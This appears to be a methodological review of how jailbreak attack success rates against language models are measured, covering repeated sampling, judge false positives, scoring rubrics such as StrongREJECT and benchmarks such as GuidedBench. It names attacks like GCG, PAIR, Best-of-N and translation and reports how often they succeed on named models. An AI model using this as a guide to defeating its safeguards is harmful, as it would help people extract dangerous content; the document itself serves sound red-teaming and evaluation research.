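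Nguyen and colleagues measured an ASR of 50% on the same model with their strictest judge. They also read the answers themselves and estimated, without formal criteria, that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success. Repeated sampling therefore produces harmful answers from Llama 2, but its ASR on ordinary harmful requests may be well below 83%.

Plain repeated sampling did much worse on commercial models from 2024. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) drew 500 answers to each of 159 HarmBench requests with random alterations to the text and another 500 without, all at a temperature of 1. They reviewed the apparent successes by hand. With the alterations, the ASR was 68% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 56% on GPT-4o and 24% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They report that these rates are 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times those for unaltered requests, which implies ASRs of roughly 19%,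 2.5% and 7% for plain repeated sampling.

| Study | Target model | Test set | Answers per request | ASR of unmodified requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 160 questions from Chu and colleagues | 50 | 83% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 50 from AdvBench | 100 | 50% (strictest judge) |
| Beyer and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 from HarmBench | 50 | 46% |
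| Beyer and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 from HarmBench | 1,000 | 65% |
| Hughes and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 159 from HarmBench | 500 | about 19% |
| Hughes and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 159 from HarmBench | 500 | about 7% |
| Hughes and colleagues | GPT-4o | 159 from HarmBench | 500 | about 2.5% |

The studies use different models, requests, temperatures and judges, so the table can't show which of these makes their results differ. But baseline strength varies too much between studies for researchers to borrow a figure from another paper.

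The results from Hughes and colleagues are also evidence that changing the prompt can raise the success rate beyond what extra attempts alone achieve, since both versions had 500 attempts. Beyer and colleagues found the same for GCG on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers per request, GCG's prompts had an ASR of 79%, compared with 46% for the unmodified requests. GCG still takes more computation for the same number of answers, because it also needs a long search.

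Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing unmodified requests with the same settings and number of answers as the attack, in addition to the usual single attempt. The difference between the two baselines shows how much the extra attempts contribute, and any success beyond the stronger baseline comes from the change to the prompt. For an attack that searches over sampling settings, the matching baseline is the same number of answers at the default setting.

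Unequal numbers of attempts also distort comparisons between prompt-based attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. When DeepInception had one answer and the rewriting attack had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, the rewriting attack had the higher ASR, at 64%. Its ASR fell to 16%, 50 points below DeepInception's, when DeepInception had five answers and the rewriting attack had a single search of up to five rounds. The single search also had fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

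### The case for counting many attempts

Best-of-K ASR is still a reasonable measure, because people can ask a chatbot the same question again and a program can do so thousands of times. Someone who needs one working answer will hardly care about 99 earlier refusals. Hughes and colleagues estimated that 100 altered attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9, and these attempts succeeded on half of the requests.

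Larsen calculated the average number of attempts a user would need to get a first fully compliant answer, and found a median of two. That figure covers only the 454 of 3,504 combinations of request and model (13%) in which the model complied at least once in 20 runs. Requests for copyrighted text were the least consistent category and had the highest rate of compliance, so many of the quick successes may involve material that is less dangerous than instructions for a weapon.

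Repeated attempts do not have to come from the same person. Jones and colleagues apply the same reasoning to all the requests that a model receives. If n requests have probabilities p₁ to pₙ of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If a thousand people each ask once, and each has a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer.

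One-shot ASR is also worth measuring because it shows how reliable an attack is, which best-of-K ASR does not. Hughes and colleagues took altered prompts that had worked once and resampled them 100 times at temperature 1. The prompts produced harmful answers 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the successes on Gemini therefore depended on chance in sampling as well as on the prompt.

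An attacker who collects hundreds of answers also has to find one that works. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the scoring model to pick the answer, as Generation Exploitation does, lowered the ASR only modestly compared with using the judge to check every answer. But Huang and colleagues had trained the scoring model and the judge in the same way on similar data, so their results were likely to match. A novice who wants technical instructions may find it much harder to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

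Both counting rules are reasonable ways to measure success. The 2023 comparison erred by using a different number of attempts for each attack and then treating the results as if they were on the same scale.

### How the ASR grows with K

Using the same K for every attack makes a comparison fairer, but the result may still depend on the K chosen. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompt-based attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One was ADV-LLM, a model trained to write strings that an attacker appends to a request. The other made random changes to letters, as Best-of-N does. ADV-LLM had the higher ASR after one attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had an ASR of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

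Sampling more answers per request can also reverse which model looks safer. In the GCG experiments by Beyer and colleagues, the attack success rate with one answer per request was 20% for Gemma 3 1B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers, it was 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama.

Measuring a thousand attempts on every request is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER that predicts the result from a smaller number. It assumes that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging the best-of-K formula over this distribution gives, for large K,

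best-of-K ASR ≈ 1 − C × K^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The term C × K^(−α) is the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. If α is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut this share in half. If α is 1, they cut it to a tenth.

This is much slower than the decline for a single request, where the chance of total failure shrinks by the same factor with every attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the difference. Easy requests succeed early, so the remaining ones increasingly have tiny success probabilities. If a test set has enough of these, the average follows a power law, even though no individual request does.

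Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three prompt-based attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the ASR after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^K, was off by 12.04 points on average.

The simpler method underestimates the success rate because it treats a request with no successes so far as impossible. For example, a request with a true success chance of 0.5% per attempt has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, but a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. SABER uses the other requests in the test set to estimate how many such cases there are.

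The Beta distribution is an assumption that doesn't fit every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the model to an attack in which some requests succeeded on nearly every draw and many others rarely or never. A single Beta curve could not represent both groups, even after the researchers added a separate group of requests with no chance of success. *Escaping Alignment* disputes that Best-of-N follows a clean power law, and suggests that an apparent speed-up at large K may come from the limited size of the test sets. Feng and colleagues themselves note that the fitted parameters describe a particular set of requests and may change with another. SABER's predictions are useful for planning a test but are weaker evidence than measured results.

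### Results across many settings

Researchers also have to decide how to combine results from attempts that use different settings. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use "Top-1" for two different calculations. Chu and colleagues count a request as a success if any attempt works. The GPTFuzzer paper, which presents a tool that generates jailbreak templates automatically, calculates a separate ASR for each template and reports the highest. If one template works on half of the requests and another works on the other half, the ASR is 100% by Chu and colleagues' rule and 50% by the GPTFuzzer rule.

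Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should report the whole range of results. They recommend giving the ASR for every setting tested, the mean and the best of these, and the union, which is the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting. They also propose a measure of how far the best setting is from the typical one:

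variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A value near 0 means that all settings work about equally well, and a value near 1 means that the best setting is exceptional. The tests covered two prompt-based attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. The settings for PAIR combined three instruction templates with one, two or three rounds of revision. Bijection learning teaches the target model a code through examples and then sends the request in that code. Its settings varied the code and the number of examples.

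| Attack | Target model | Settings | Mean ASR | Best ASR | Union | Variant sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

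On Mistral-7B, bijection learning has a higher success rate than PAIR at its best setting, but a clearly lower one when averaged across its settings. Someone who replicated the attack with an arbitrary setting would usually get a success rate far below the published maximum.

Maple and colleagues accept that the best ASR is meaningful, since attackers will use the best setting, and they want papers to keep reporting it. But they argue that it can also understate the danger, because different settings succeed on different requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting for bijection learning worked on 17 of the 100 requests, while 43 succeeded under at least one setting.

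The union has the same weakness as the original result for Generation Exploitation, because it counts many attempts. For bijection learning, it uses 36 answers per request, one under each setting, while the best ASR uses only one. Some of the rise from 17% to 43% could come from the extra answers alone. Drawing 36 answers per request under the best setting would show how much of the rise depends on using different settings.

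## Who decides that an attack succeeded, and how often is the judge wrong?

An ASR counts the answers that a judge accepts, so the same answers can give different rates under different judges. Many researchers borrow their judge from earlier work. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. Only five papers had their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Trained classifiers were used as judges in 39 papers, language models in 35, lists of refusal phrases in 14 and people in 13, and papers often combined them.

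### Four kinds of judge

A word list counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no listed refusal phrase. This check takes little compute and always gives the same verdict for the same answer. However, it accepts vague or irrelevant text, and it can reject harmful answers because the lists include ordinary words. The list that Wan and colleagues tested has 37 entries, including "cannot", "never" and "is not", any of which could appear in working instructions. In one experiment, they disabled refusal inside two Llama models, which then complied with most requests. Six of their eight judges accepted between 86.5% and 97.1% of the answers, but the word list accepted only 76.5% for one model and 83.1% for the other. It probably rejected harmful answers that contained a listed phrase, though nobody labelled these answers by hand.

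A trained classifier is a model that learned from labelled examples to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Its errors depend on its training and on the text it receives. OpenAI's Moderation service has no category for misinformation, and many of the successes it missed were answers to requests for misinformation. It also reads only the answer, not the request, and in the same study it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The HarmBench classifier reads both the request and the answer, but it missed 16 of 26 successful answers from Llama 3. Of those 16, 14 were fake news, fake reviews or similar material.

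A language model can also act as the judge by following written instructions, called a rubric. Its verdicts depend on the model, the wording of the rubric and the score that counts as a success. When GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got an ASR of 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Language models can mistake a harmful answer for a refusal because it opens with an apology. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) put a refusal sentence in front of answers that three small language models had correctly judged harmful. The models changed their verdict in 39% to 88% of cases, although the highest figure comes from only 16 answers.

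Researchers usually check other judges against human reviewers, who are expensive and don't always agree. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), nine reviewers labeled the same 40 answers. The reliability of their final verdicts was 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Reliability was lower for the two ratings behind each verdict, at 0.54 for whether the answer treated the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave practical help. Reviewers can also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. Wan and colleagues note that a programmer can tell whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

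Human labels from different studies may also follow different definitions. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), an answer with broken code could count as harmful if the model was trying to comply. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) required answers to highly technical requests to be specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess their accuracy.

### How judge errors change the success rate

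Let a be the true success rate, meaning the share of answers that meet the researchers' definition of success. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of real successes that the judge accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts. Correctly accepted successes therefore make up TPR × a of all answers, and wrongly accepted failures make up FPR × (1 − a). Adding the two gives the ASR that the judge will report on average, when each request gets one answer:

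expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different even when it is equally accurate on both. In their example, half of each model's answers are real successes, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. The expected ASR is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model's answers, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second's.

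False positives matter most when an attack rarely works, because almost all the answers are then failures. Wan and colleagues gave eight judges the same 1,040 answers, which two Llama models had produced under a GCG attack with a small search budget. The first author labelled 48 answers as successes and 992 as failures, so the true ASR by that standard was 4.6%. The table shows six of the judges.

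| Judge | Successes accepted (of 48) | Failures accepted (of 992) | FPR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 45 | 20 | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 13 | 45 | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, score from 1 to 5 | 32 | 16 | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no with stated criteria | 39 | 8 | 0.8% | 4.5% |

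The GPT-4o judge with a five-point scale measured the correct attack success rate even though it missed a third of the successes, because its 16 false positives offset its 16 misses. An accurate rate can therefore hide many wrong verdicts. OpenAI Moderation's rate was only one percentage point too high, but more than three quarters of the answers it counted as successes were failures.

The choice of judge also changed which model appeared more vulnerable. Llama 2 had the higher ASR under the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3), while Llama 3 had the higher ASR under OpenAI Moderation (7.7% against 3.5% for Llama 2). The human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. These labels come from one person and one test set, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than as ground truth.

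Error rates can also vary by attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks using nonsense characters may lead models to give confused answers that judges mistake for harmful ones. Decoding-based attacks have a similar problem. In the original Generation Exploitation experiments, the judge flagged some answers that consisted only of special tokens, such as the end-of-text marker, and Huang and colleagues had to filter these out.

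### How false positives accumulate

Under best-of-K counting, false positives add up in the same way as real successes. If all K answers to a request are failures, and the judge wrongly accepts each one with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − f)^K

With f = 1%, the formula gives 39.5% for 50 answers and about 98% for 392, the number that Generation Exploitation drew for each request. With 392 answers per request, a judge that correctly labels 99% of harmless answers would therefore report an ASR of about 98% for an attack that never worked. The next table applies the formula to three false positive rates that Wan and colleagues measured.

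| Judge | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.6% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no with stated criteria | 0.8% | 7.8% | 33.3% | 95.8% |
| List of refusal phrases | 2.7% | 24.1% | 74.8% | almost 100% |

This favours any attack that draws many answers. Suppose one attack draws a single answer and truly succeeds on 30% of requests, while another draws 392 answers and never succeeds. With a judge that has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the measured ASR would be about 28% for the first attack (0.9 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.70) and 98% for the second. Searches over sampling settings, plain repeated sampling and Best-of-N all benefit from this effect. A fixed template with one answer per request barely benefits.

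Real judges' errors aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide. If false positives cluster on a few requests, fewer requests will count as false successes than the table predicts. But the table's rates come from answers that were mostly refusals, which are easy to reject. High temperatures produce more incoherent text, and a word list will accept nearly all of it.

In Generation Exploitation, the judge evaluates only the answer that the scoring model picks, so a harmless answer is counted as a successful attack only if both models misjudge it. This may limit the accumulation of false positives, but it helps less if the models' similar training leads them to make the same mistakes.

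### Eight attacks under three judges

The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues show how much a ranking of attacks can depend on the judge. They tested eight prompt-based attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. The judges were a word list, the classifier from the Generation Exploitation experiments, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model applying StrongREJECT, a rubric for rating how specific and convincing an answer is.

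The table gives the average ASR over the three models. The second column is the number of final answers per request available for judging, which can be lower than the number the target model generated.

| Attack | Answers judged | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3 with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
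| Repeated rewriting | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranks first under the word list and the classifier but last under the rubric. It translates the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the answer back into English. When Nguyen and colleagues read the selected answers from Vicuna, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request, apparently because the model treated translation as its task. The word list counts such answers as successes because they contain no refusal.

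The top three attacks under the word list all had several answers per request. Accumulating false positives could explain their ranking, but the attacks also elicit different kinds of answers, and the table cannot separate the two effects.

The classifier is stricter than the rubric on some attacks and more lenient on others. It gave DeepInception no successes on any model, while the rubric gave it 37.3%. DeepInception's answers take the form of nested fiction, which the classifier may not label as harmful. For translation, the classifier's rate was 23 times the rubric's. The word list does not always give the highest rate, since for persuasive rewording on Vicuna it gave 92% and the rubric gave 100%.

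DeepInception and repeated rewriting swapped ranks on Vicuna when their search budgets changed, even though the rubric judge scored both rounds. A better judge would therefore not have solved every problem with the comparison.

In the test of unmodified requests, each request had 100 answers, so even a low rate of judge error could produce false successes. The rubric's ASR of 50% came closest to the estimate of about 42% from informal reading. If that estimate is right, 29 of the 50 requests had no real success, and the rubric reported a success for at least four of them. If the Qwen3 judge had scored all 100 answers to each of those 29 requests independently, a false positive rate of about 0.15% would have been enough to produce four false successes. For the classifier, which reported an ASR of 80%, the corresponding rate is about 1%.

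The study also covers only three small models and 50 requests. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels. The same Qwen3 model also wrote the prompts for persuasive rewording and guided PAIR's search, so its scores may be biased towards answers it helped to produce. The researchers could not fully document which answers each judge received, and they make no claims of statistical significance.

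### An audit with 6,642 human labels

Schwinn and colleagues tested whether language-model and classifier judges remain accurate on answers from jailbreaks. They used 100 HarmBench requests to attack four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The methods were repeated sampling of unmodified requests, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a judge's feedback in its search, PAIR, and Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts per request.

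A StrongREJECT judge first scored the answers, and people then rated only those it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. A check of 90 assignments from the hired labellers found 95% agreement on whether an answer was harmful.

The published summary of the labels appears to swap two percentages. It lists 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The paper also reports fewer answers at higher harm ratings, which fits a harmless majority. The StrongREJECT judge was therefore wrong about nearly four in five of the answers that people labelled.

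The team then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's. The average accuracy across judges was close to chance, though the paper gives it as 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption.

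Judge errors could change which attack looks best. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR until the team multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that are real successes). After that correction, it had the lowest.

The drop from first to last may overstate the problem, because multiplying by precision treats every successful request as if it depended on one flagged answer. If a request has ten flagged answers, the chance that at least one is a real success is usually higher than the precision for a single answer. Nobody labelled the answers that the StrongREJECT judge rejected, so the correction also cannot add successes that the judge missed.

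The test was also unusually hard because one judge had already misclassified every harmless answer in it, and other judges may have similar weaknesses. It left out the obvious refusals, which judges handle well. If a judge correctly rejects 900 refusals and guesses on 100 difficult answers, it is 95% accurate on the whole set but 50% accurate on the difficult part. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 real successes.

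For best-of-K ASR, though, the difficult answers matter most, because a request counts as a success if the judge wrongly accepts one harmless answer, however many refusals it correctly rejects. The audit is therefore a useful warning about errors on the few answers that can turn a request into a success, even though it is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy on all answers.

### The same classifier on a less selective test set

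Gao found that the HarmBench classifier did much better on 596 answers to HarmBench requests. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao used the majority verdict. The answers came from many models and attacks, without the filter that Schwinn and colleagues applied. Gao compared the classifier with three small language models that followed a short rubric.

The last two columns of the table below follow from Gao's precision and recall figures and the roughly 270 answers that people labelled harmful. By those labels, the true success rate was about 45%.

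| Judge | Precision | Recall | Measured success rate | Rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

The same answers gave success rates from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The classifier accepted too many answers as successful attacks, and the language models missed many harmful ones. Gao had not tuned the rubric for these models, and larger language models might do better. The test set may also have favored the classifier, since the HarmBench team built the set to validate it.

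Gao's figures imply that the classifier accepted about 16% of the harmless answers. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the same classifier accepted only 0.6%. Most of the harmless answers in that experiment were refusals, while Gao's set probably contained more answers that engaged with the request without fulfilling it. A false positive rate measured on one set of answers may therefore be far too low for another.

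Judges also did better in other recent tests than in the audit. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The most accurate was JADES, which breaks a request into parts and scores how well the answer covers each one. It was right on 92.3% of the answers in the first set and 95.2% in the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The second set contained no refusals, which are easy to judge, so they can't explain the high accuracy there.

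Accuracy alone can mislead when most answers are failures. On Mu's second set, where 73 of 330 answers were real successes, the JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but about a third of the answers it accepted were failures. Even with JADES, false successes become likely over many attempts. At a false positive rate of 3.9%, 50 harmless answers would have an 86% chance of producing at least one false success if the errors were independent.

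### Which remedies help

Correcting the ASR for the judge's precision works only if the judge finds most of the real successes. When each request gets one answer, the product of ASR and precision equals TPR × a. In Gao's data, this brings the classifier's 53% down to 44%, close to the true 45%, because its TPR is nearly 1. For Phi-3.5-mini, the correction lowers a rate that was already too low. If both error rates are known, solving the earlier formula for a corrects for misses as well:

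a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Both corrections need error rates measured on the same attack and target model. Precision also falls when real successes are rarer, even if the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same, so applying the precision from a strong attack to a weak one would overstate the weak attack's success rate.

Researchers can measure a judge's error rates before relying on it by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* labelled 600 answers from four models and found that its three-judge system agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of them. A second person independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and the two people's agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

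Schwinn and colleagues found that collecting several flagged answers for each request gives a more reliable result than stopping at the first one. But the number needed depends on how many answers the attack draws. If a judge sees 392 harmless answers and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others, it will flag about four on average. Requiring two flagged answers would barely help, because there is a 90% chance that the judge would flag at least two.

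They also selected the 41 requests that judges handled most accurately, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Part of this gain is automatic, since they chose the requests by the same measure they wanted to improve. The selection also leaves out the kinds of harm that are hardest to judge.

Rating parts or qualities of an answer separately seems to reduce false positives. JADES and StrongREJECT, which both do this, had the lowest false positive rates in Mu's comparison. Mu used the same language model for all five judges that needed one, so their differences came from the method of judging. One test set comes from the team behind JADES and the other from the team behind JailMeter, another of the six judges. This may favour those two judges, but JADES also ranked first on JailMeter's set.

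*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes asking the same judge several times and accepting an answer only if every verdict is positive. This removes false positives caused by randomness in the judge's sampling. It doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake every time, and the stricter rule will also reject some real successes.

Combining different judges has worked less well. In the audit, their average scores did not clearly match human ratings, and sometimes nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict. Changing the score needed for a positive verdict did not help much either.

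*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for Garak, a program that runs many kinds of attack automatically. In 22 of 25 attack categories, Garak's own judges and a language model disagreed on more than 5% of the answers. Across those categories, Garak's mostly rule-based judges were right 72% of the time, the best language model 89%, and a majority vote of three language models 88%. These accuracies were measured against the verdicts of another language model, which agreed with a person on 93% of 200 answers.

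For best-of-K tests, the most direct check is for people to read the answers that the judge flagged as successes, as Hughes and colleagues did for Best-of-N. This is manageable for a few hundred requests because a reviewer can stop after finding one real success for each request. It removes most false positives, however many answers the attack produced. Reviewers also need to read a sample of the rejected answers to find successes that the judge missed.

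## How good are the answers that a jailbreak elicits?

A jailbreak can get past a model's refusal and still elicit a useless answer. In jailbreak research, the "quality" of an answer can mean four things: it is not a refusal, it addresses the request, it is specific and convincing, or it is correct. Matching answers against a list of refusal phrases checks only for refusals. Most language-model judges also check whether the answer addresses the request, and some rate how specific it is. Few studies check whether the answer is correct, because that requires expert knowledge or a reference answer.

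### The StrongREJECT score

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed the StrongREJECT rubric to measure how much an answer would help an attacker. A language model reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer is a refusal. It then gives two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how specific the answer is and one for how convincing it is. The score is

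score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the rating for specificity and c is the rating for convincingness. Subtracting 1 from a rating and dividing by 4 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and the formula averages the two rescaled ratings.

Suppose developers trained a model to refuse questions about baking, and someone used a jailbreak to ask it for a bread recipe. These invented ratings show how five possible answers would score.

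| Answer | r | s | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| A story about a baker, with no recipe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.125 |
| "Mix flour, water and yeast, let it rise, then bake it" | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| A full recipe with the oven at 120 °C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| A full recipe with the oven at 220 °C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The rubric measures how convincing an answer is, so a wrong answer can still score well. For example, a bread recipe that sets the oven to 120 °C, which is far too cool, gets full marks if the judge overlooks the mistake.

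Souly and colleagues compared automated scores with human ratings. Five paid workers rated 1,361 answers from four models under 17 jailbreaks, and the team took each answer's median rating on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, StrongREJECT scores averaged 0.01 higher than the human ratings, while scores based on a list of refusal phrases averaged 0.48 higher. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, StrongREJECT's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.85 with the workers' ranking. The phrase list's ranking had a correlation of −0.39, so it tended to place worse jailbreaks higher.

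### Answers that miss the request

Some attacks get a response that doesn't answer the request. An earlier paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were generally empty or incoherent. Nguyen and colleagues found that many answers to translated requests were only the request translated back into English.

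*JailMeter* presents a judge for cases like these, which uses GPT-4o-mini in five roles. One splits the answer into pieces, and another selects the pieces that bear on the original request. Two more rate the selection for relevance and conciseness, and their comments guide the next selection. The quality of a selection is

quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness)

where both ratings run from 0 to 1 and β sets the penalty for surplus text. The process repeats until the quality stops improving or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The fifth role then judges whether the selected evidence gives a complete answer. The aim is to strip out disclaimers, fictional framing and other text that the jailbreak adds.

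JailMeter's developers tested it on 330 answers with no obvious refusals, 73 of which they had labelled as successes. It agreed with 97.3% of the labels. StrongREJECT agreed with 80.9% but found only 26% of the successes. Its accuracy was hardly better than the 77.9% scored by a judge built on Llama Guard, which rejected every answer.

Selecting evidence explains only part of JailMeter's lead. The fifth role was already 87.9% accurate when it judged whole answers. One round of selection raised this to 90.9%, and repeated rounds raised it to 97.3%. In Mu's comparison on the same answers, JailMeter did worse and JADES came first.

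JailMeter's developers also retested 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models, using a smaller judge they had trained on JailMeter's verdicts. Several attacks that restate, split up or repeatedly revise the request had much lower ASRs than their original papers reported. The developers attribute this to the request drifting from its original meaning as the attack rewrites it. A change of judge can also lower an ASR, so the effect of drift alone is uncertain.

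### Scoring guides for individual requests

With a general rubric, the judge must decide what a complete answer would contain. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the Generation Exploitation team) instead provides a separate guide for each of 200 harmful requests. Each guide lists things the answer should name and steps it should explain, with an average of 4.3 items per guide. Six safety experts reviewed the guides.

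A guide for the bread recipe might list the ingredients, the kneading, the rising time and the oven temperature. An answer that covered three of the four would score 0.75. GuidedBench's ASR is the average of these scores over n requests:

ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ (points covered by answer i / points in guide i)

The team tested ten attacks on two Llama models and ran six of them on GPT and Claude models as well. None of the ten changes how the model samples its answer.

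| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 16.6% | 42.4% |
| SCAV (changes the model's internal activations) | 34.7% | 17.6% |
| GPTFuzzer | 2.9% | 37.7% |
| PAIR | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| DeepInception | 6.3% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| TAP | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| DRA (has the model reconstruct a disguised request) | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| MultiJail (translates the request) | 2.3% | 5.0% |
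| FSJ (puts example answers in the prompt) | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Huang, Wang and colleagues contrast the best average ASR on GuidedBench, about 30%, with claims of more than 90% on earlier benchmarks. But GuidedBench gives partial credit, so its ASR is on a different scale. If every answer covered 30% of its guide, the GuidedBench score would be 30%, though a yes-or-no judge might accept them all. A low score can therefore mean a few complete answers or many partial ones.

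The team also measured how often judges accepted answers that had clearly failed. A language model sorted these answers by type of failure. A few of the answers contained some harmful information, so the rates are approximate.

| Type of failure | List of refusal phrases | HarmBench judge | StrongREJECT | GuidedBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rephrases the request | 87.6% | 63.6% | 16.5% | 5.2% |
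| Garbled text | 74.2% | 36.3% | 11.4% | 3.6% |
| Misunderstands the request | 72.7% | 22.2% | 38.8% | 7.1% |
| Gives only general advice | 35.8% | 13.3% | 24.6% | 9.1% |
| Agrees, then refuses | 7.7% | 30.8% | 21.5% | 5.6% |

A judge that accepts garbled text will therefore overrate sampling at very high temperatures, and one that accepts misunderstandings will overrate translation and rewording.

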